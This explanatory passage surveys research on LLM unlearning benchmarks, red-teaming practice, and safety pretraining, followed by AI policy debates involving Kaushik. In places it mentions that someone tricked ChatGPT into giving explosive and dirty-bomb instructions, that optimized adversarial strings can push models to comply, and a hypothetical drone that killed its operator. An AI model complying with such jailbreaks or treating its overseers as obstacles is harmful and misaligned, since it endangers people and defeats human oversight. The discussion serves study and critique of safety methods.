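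In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) remove the need for drafts by having a language model write several versions of a text, each with a different hidden watermark. The creator publishes only one. In their experiment, the method detected all four benchmarks they had planted in a model's training data, while dataset inference detected at most two.

### Making a model forget invented authors

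If a model did train on someone's personal data, that person may want it removed. Retraining without the data would remove it, but retraining a large model is very expensive. Unlearning is an attempt to get the same result by adjusting the finished model. Its success is hard to check, because a model that refuses to answer a question may still contain the answer, and the same fact may have come from several sources.

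*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which Lipton co-authored, avoids the problem of multiple sources by using people who don't exist. The researchers had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. At first, too many of these authors were similar, often born around 1975 and with "echoes" or "whispers" in their book titles, so the researchers specified each author's birthplace, genre, parents' jobs and other details. They then trained two language models on the answers. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors and remember the rest.

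Since the researchers control the training, they can also build the ideal result, a model that trained only on the authors to be kept. They compare the unlearned model with this reference model by means of a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of five false answers / probability of a reworded true answer

For example, the true answer may be that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, and a false one that she writes romance. If the false answers have an average probability of 0.1 and the true one 0.4, the ratio is 0.25, which suggests that the model has learned the fact. The full calculation also adjusts for the length of the answers. Using a reworded answer helps catch a model that has only stopped repeating the original sentence.

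TOFU gives each unlearned model two scores, forget quality and model utility. Forget quality is the p-value from a test of whether the truth ratios for the forgotten authors are distributed differently in the unlearned model and the reference model. A low value means the two are easy to tell apart, so the unlearning has failed. A high value is weaker evidence that it has worked, particularly when only two authors are to be forgotten, because they have just 40 questions between them and a test on so few questions can miss a real difference. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine measures of how well the model still answers questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and the wider world. Because the mean is harmonic, one very bad result pulls the whole score down.

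Maini and colleagues tried four methods. One trained the model to make the right answers about the forgotten authors less likely. Two others did the same while trying to preserve the model's behavior on the remaining authors, and the last trained the model to reply that it didn't know. None of them worked. With two authors to forget, the models stayed useful, but forget quality never exceeded 0.01, and doubling the amount of unlearning did not raise it to 0.05. With more authors, some models reached a high forget quality but became unusable. When asked about one author's future plans, a model began a sentence about a series of books and then repeated the word "running".

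### Whether unlearning benchmarks can be trusted

TOFU soon became popular. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that 31% of 72 unlearning papers from that year used TOFU or WMDP, a benchmark of dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security. They argue that such benchmarks are "limited measures of progress in the best case" and can be misleading.

Thaker and colleagues mainly object that the benchmarks ask separately about what a model should forget and what it should keep. When they made simple changes to the questions to connect the two, supposedly forgotten information reappeared or the model did much worse on what it should have kept. They used only ordinary questions that a harmless user might ask. They also object that researchers can unintentionally design a method around the test questions.

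The TOFU paper warns that its benchmark leaves things out. For instance, it gives researchers the exact data a model should forget, whereas someone responding to a real request would first have to find that data. Thaker and her co-authors found that most papers using such benchmarks still cite them uncritically, a good example of the inflated claims that Lipton and Steinhardt complained about.

In response to wider doubts about unlearning tests, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), including Lipton, Kolter and Maini, tested the measures themselves in *OpenUnlearning*. They trained 30 models on the facts to be forgotten, in various forms, and 30 on similar data without those facts. A faithful measure should tell the two groups apart. It should also be robust. If it indicates that a model has forgotten something, that result should hold after harmless changes, such as storing the model's weights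 less precisely, and the model should not relearn the forgotten facts faster than a model that never learned them.

| Measure | Faithfulness | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (Min-K%) | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

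Extraction strength, which ranked first, depends on how much of an answer the model needs before it completes the rest. TOFU's truth ratio was the most faithful of the 12 measures but did poorly in the relearning test. A model can therefore seem to have forgotten the authors and still relearn the facts suspiciously fast.

Dorna and colleagues also compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU. The method that suppressed the forgotten facts most thoroughly ranked last overall because its answers differed so much from the reference model's that they revealed something had been removed. The ranking changed a lot depending on how the scores were combined, so a claim that one method is best means little without the scoring rule. The study seriously addresses which measures to use, but it tested the measures on a single small model and only on TOFU's own task. It also doesn't address Thaker's objection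 about questions that connect forgotten and retained facts.

Scores on TOFU have risen a great deal since 2024. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) already reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the two-author task, where the original methods had failed. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) reports that adding steps to existing methods raised their average scores for forgetting and retention from about 0.75 to 0.90. Researchers have also begun to look beyond facts that a model learns in a short final stage of training. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) includes a test of whether unlearning can erase the traces of random noise that other researchers had added to individual texts during pretraining.

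Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present the most discouraging recent evidence in *K-Bench*, a test of unlearning in AI agents, which search for information and use software tools. They gave the agents invented personal details and counted a leak whenever one appeared anywhere in an agent's work, including its written reasoning and search results. When the details were in the prompt or in a database, agents leaked them in 22% to 86% of queries, while tests like TOFU detected no leak. The comparison is a little unfair to TOFU, because its creators designed it to test what a model has learned, and changing a model can't delete a record from a database.

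The result for details stored in the model itself is harder to dismiss. Yu and colleagues ran 20 published methods for removing such details and could not show that any of them worked. Some left the details easy to extract, while others made the agent unusable or failed to match a model retrained without the details. One method, which trained the model to refuse, withstood their attempts to extract the details, but they could not verify that the details were gone. The only technique that blocked the chosen details and left the agent otherwise usable corrupts the input before the model processes it. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the details are presumably still there.

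## AI safety and public policy

Nobody can yet reliably remove what a language model has learned, so developers who worry about harmful output look for it before they release a model or try to keep the model from learning to produce it. Lipton has co-written papers on both approaches. Divyansh Kaushik left research to work on policy in Washington, where he has argued about how people should discuss AI's dangers and what the government should do about them.

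### What red-teaming can prove

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or produce harmful output. The US military was using the term by the 1960s, when a "red team" stood in for the Soviet Union, and computer security specialists later adopted it. A 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, mentioned red-teaming eight times and required federal agencies to develop guidelines for it. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Michael Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, including Lipton, asked what the term means in practice. All of them were at Carnegie Mellon.

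They examined public accounts of six exercises: tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and an event at the hacker conference DEF CON. The exercises had little in common. In two of them, testing lasted six or seven months before release. In others, crowd workers or conference visitors had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to seek the harmful outputs that were easiest to get. If such a group finds nothing in some area of risk, it may not have looked there.

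All six exercises found problems, and they seem to have caught some that more systematic tests had missed. None led to a decision not to release the model. It was often unclear what the developers had fixed or whether the fixes had worked. Only three of the six accounts gave examples of the harmful output, only one included a full set of attacks (38,961 of them), and none gave the full cost.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that red-teaming is useful, but that offering it as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures people without making them much safer. They relied on what developers chose to publish, and companies may test more carefully in private. This limits what readers can conclude about the companies from the study, but regulators who see only the published accounts have the same limited evidence.

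A second part of the study, a survey of 104 research papers, is less convincing. Feffer and colleagues call a risk "dissentive" if people disagree about what counts as harmful, as with hate speech, and "consentive" if everyone agrees that the output should never appear, as with leaked private data. They found 69 papers on dissentive risks alone and 19 on consentive risks alone, and concluded that researchers had put too much effort into output that may be acceptable in some contexts. But disagreement about where a harm begins doesn't make its worst cases less serious. Feffer and colleagues count instructions for building a bomb as dissentive, partly because similar information is easy to find elsewhere, yet many people who worry about misuse would rank bomb-making among their biggest concerns.

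Feffer and colleagues' recommendations don't depend on this classification. They say a report on a red-teaming exercise should at least state the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what the developer did about the findings and how else the model was tested. They also wrote a list of questions for testers to answer before, during and after an exercise, such as which version of the model they are testing, whether their resources match a real attacker's, and who is responsible for fixing what they find. They present the list as a starting point and did not test whether using it improves exercises.

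Some of these doubts persisted. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team acknowledged "many open questions" about how to do red teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argued that most efforts still focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models.

### Building safety into pretraining

Developers usually pretrain a model on a huge collection of text and only afterwards train it to refuse harmful requests. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, with Lipton and Kolter among the co-authors, argue that this leaves what the model learned earlier largely in place. They changed the pretraining text instead. In the version they presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Maini and colleagues describe four steps:

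1. **Filtering.** Two classifiers score each web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5, and the higher score counts.
2. **Rewriting.** A language model rewrites texts with scores of 1 to 3, keeping the facts but adding context. A web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
3. **Refusals.** Texts with scores of 4 or 5 become dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant declines and explains why. Some of these dialogues then become educational articles, which the researchers call moral education.
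4. **Warning tags.** The researchers insert a special marker throughout harmful texts, so that the model learns to expect it near such material. When the model later writes an answer, the software compares several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker.

The researchers tried this on models with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is very small by current standards. They then gave all the models ordinary safety training, after which every model refused most harmful requests. Next they trained the models on school math problems, as a customer might harmlessly do, and tested them again. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after the math training.

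| Pretraining text | Complied |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only texts with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten texts added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education added as well | 20.0% |
| With warning tags and filtered answers as well | 8.4% |

Removing harmful text without making any other change made the model slightly worse, perhaps because it had never seen such text and had not learned how to respond to it. The tags also had to be added early. When the researchers introduced them only after pretraining, the model complied with about 30% of requests.

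The paper adds one step at a time, as Lipton and Steinhardt had recommended in 2018, but its data don't support all of its claims. It credits moral education with the largest gain, although that step lowered the rate by 5.1 percentage points and the refusals lowered it by 8.5. It also suggests that the model "begins to internalize principles", which a count of refusals can't show. Lipton had criticized this sort of language seven years earlier.

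The average score on nine general tests barely changed (42.8% with unfiltered text and 42.9% with the first three steps), though the math score fell from 7.0% to 4.7%. The paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests, but its results section reports no apparent increase. The last line of the table also depends on software that filters the model's answers as it writes them. Someone with their own copy of the model could leave out the filter and face only the defenses that came from training.

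Maini and his co-authors used their safety data from the start of pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), including Maini but not Lipton, tried starting later in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Each model saw only safe text for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of pretraining, and the safety data after that.

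The best time to start depended on whether the model would use the filter when writing its answers. Without the filter, models that started at 20% or 60% were generally the safest, and after the extra training in math, starting at about 20% worked best. With the filter, starting at once was usually best because it gives the model the most practice in linking the tags to harmful text. But when attackers added a string of characters optimized to make the model comply, filtered models resisted better if they had started at 20% or 60%.

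A model that starts seeing safety data later also sees less of it, so the experiment changes the timing and the amount together. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data did not consistently make a model safer. This rules out the amount as the whole explanation, but the best starting point could still be a compromise between seeing enough safety data and seeing it at the right time. Giving every model the same amount would help separate the two effects.

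Other researchers have tested a similar approach. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text during pretraining complements later safety training and has only a marginal effect on general abilities.

### When a crowd worker is a research subject

Kaushik had paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews. In *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022), Kaushik, Lipton and the Carnegie Mellon ethicist Alex John London tried to work out when such workers are research subjects, like volunteers in a drug trial, and when they are temporary research staff. If they are subjects, a US university that accepts federal money would normally need its ethics board to look at the study.

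Under the US regulations known as the Common Rule, a living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them through intervention or interaction and then uses, studies or analyzes it. Another clause covers identifiable private information. The word "about" makes the definition difficult to apply to workers, who can supply information about something other than themselves.

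In some cases, it is clear whether workers are research subjects or staff. In an earlier experiment, Kaushik and other colleagues paid one group of workers 15 cents for each question they wrote about a passage, and paid another group an extra 15 cents for each question that fooled a model. Those workers were subjects because the researchers compared what the two groups wrote. If researchers hire people to label the nouns and verbs in a text and train a model on the labels, they are analyzing language, and the workers are more like staff. By that reasoning, the people who edited the film reviews were probably staff too.

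Kaushik and colleagues point out a loophole in some universities' review policies. One team could collect information about workers and publish it in anonymous form without analyzing it, and another team could then do the analysis. Neither study would need review, but a single study that did both would, even though the workers would go through the same thing.

Researchers also can't decide that their own study is harmless enough to be exempt, because the ethics board has to certify that. Boaz Shmueli and colleagues counted 703 papers using crowd workers that appeared at the main language-processing conferences from 2015 to 2020. Only 14 mentioned a review or an exemption. Some of the others may have had a review without mentioning it, and some may not have needed one.

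### The drone story and the nuclear comparison

By 2023 Kaushik was working at the Federation of American Scientists. That year he and Matt Korda, who studies nuclear weapons there, published an article in Vox, *Panic about overhyped AI risk could lead to the wrong kind of regulation*.

They begin with a story that had just spread worldwide. According to Undark, Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, seemed to describe a simulation in which a drone ordered to destroy missile sites killed its human operator when the operator interfered. Hamilton soon explained that this was only a thought experiment and that nobody had run such a simulation. Vox itself had covered the story.

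Kaushik and Korda argue that the demand for AI stories rewards exaggeration and distracts from effective policy, and that constant alarm is a poor way to manage even a real risk. They acknowledge the dangers. One of them had tricked ChatGPT into giving instructions for explosives and for adding radioactive material to make a dirty bomb. They also accept that warnings about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, may prove accurate "in the medium to long term".

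Next they object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of technology with no use except to destroy or threaten, and only states control them. AI includes social media algorithms and medical diagnosis, and private citizens can easily use it. The two therefore need different kinds of regulation. Efforts to reduce nuclear risk aim either to eliminate the weapons or to regulate them step by step, but eliminating AI would also eliminate its benefits.

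The best-known comparison of this kind is a one-sentence statement that hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed in May 2023. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Its signatories can fairly reply to Kaushik and Korda that the statement compares how much attention the risks deserve, and doesn't imply that the technologies are alike or need the same rules. Pandemics and nuclear war also have little in common except the number of people they could kill.

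The differences that Kaushik and Korda list can also be used against their argument. A dangerous technology that private citizens can easily use is harder to control than one that only states possess, as their own dirty-bomb example suggests. The drone story was a false report, but that doesn't show whether an AI system could treat its operator as an obstacle. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have since published cases of their own models misbehaving. Those cases don't establish a risk of extinction, but people who worry about unintended behavior can now cite them instead of an invented simulation.

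Kaushik and Korda's objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons is stronger when someone uses the comparison to suggest how an AI disaster would unfold. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, argues that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It also says that advances in AI demand urgent policy responses.

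The Vox article draws only a little on Kaushik's research. His work on benchmarks gave him good reason to distrust impressive claims, but it was about what models had learned from datasets and can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

### Federal money for trustworthy AI

Kaushik's training is more directly useful in *Trust Issues*, an analysis that the Federation of American Scientists released in September 2023 and lists among his publications. It estimates how much of the National Science Foundation's AI research money went to making AI trustworthy. The analysts' search found about 1,000 grants a year from the foundation's computing division for fiscal years 2018 to 2022, and they drew 100 at random from each year. They read the titles and abstracts, set aside grants that were not about AI and sorted the rest by their main aim.

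They estimated that 10% to 15% of the AI funding each year went to projects focused mainly on trustworthy AI. Including projects with a partial focus raised the figure to about 18%. Robustness, which covers distribution shift, received about 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. Privacy grew from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022, although the summary gives 0.1% and about 5%. Programs devoted specifically to trustworthy AI received about $20 million a year out of nearly $800 million.

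The analysts warn that these figures are rough and rest on their own judgment. The sample also has at most 100 grants a year, so 2% of the money may come from one or two typical grants, and a real change in funding for fairness or interpretability could easily go unnoticed. Sorting by abstract adds another problem because, as the argument in *Mythos* suggests, researchers can promise an "interpretable" model without saying what they mean.

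The federation mainly recommended that the foundation create larger programs for specific problems in trustworthy AI, especially those involving large models such as GPT-4. These programs would fund research that companies may have too little incentive to do themselves. The federation also suggested asking every applicant for AI funding how their project would help make AI trustworthy, though this might mostly improve the wording of applications rather than the research.

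### Energy Department computing and China

In 2024 Kaushik testified to the Senate's energy committee about the Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Divyansh Kaushik*, he urged the department to develop AI for national security, energy and science. He also said its laboratories were well placed to build tools for testing other AI models, especially for risks of weapons proliferation.

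Most of the testimony is about China. Kaushik told the senators that China had raised its research budget by about 10% a year for seven years and was also acquiring American technology through espionage. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to assist state intelligence work, so even well-meaning researchers might have to hand over what they learn. He counted at least 60 papers from 2024 that scientists at the department's laboratories wrote with colleagues at seven Chinese universities with close military ties. That count doesn't show that anyone shared anything sensitive.

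He nevertheless opposed a blanket ban on hiring people from particular countries. According to his figures, 59% of top AI researchers worked in the United States, but only 20% had earned their first degrees there. He wanted precise measures against the few who abuse the system, whom he put at "1 in 1000". The number comes from a remark by Bill Evanina, a former counterintelligence chief, that 99.9% of Chinese students were in the country legitimately. That remark sounds more like a figure of speech than a measurement, and is a weak basis for deciding how strict the rules should be.

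Kaushik was sometimes less restrained than he had asked others to be. A year after calling for "sober scrutiny" of AI, he described China's ambitions as "a clear and present danger" to the American way of life. He testified as a senior fellow of American Policy Ventures, and the biography attached to his testimony doesn't mention Beacon Global Strategies, the firm he had recently joined. Beacon advises on public policy, government procurement and geopolitical risk, so its clients may well have a stake in the policies he discusses.

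His research qualifies him to judge how good a laboratory's tests of an AI model are, but it has much less to do with how dangerous China is or how to balance security against openness. His arguments on those questions depend on budgets, laws, migration figures and a view of American interests, so another machine-learning researcher could accept all his experiments and still disagree.
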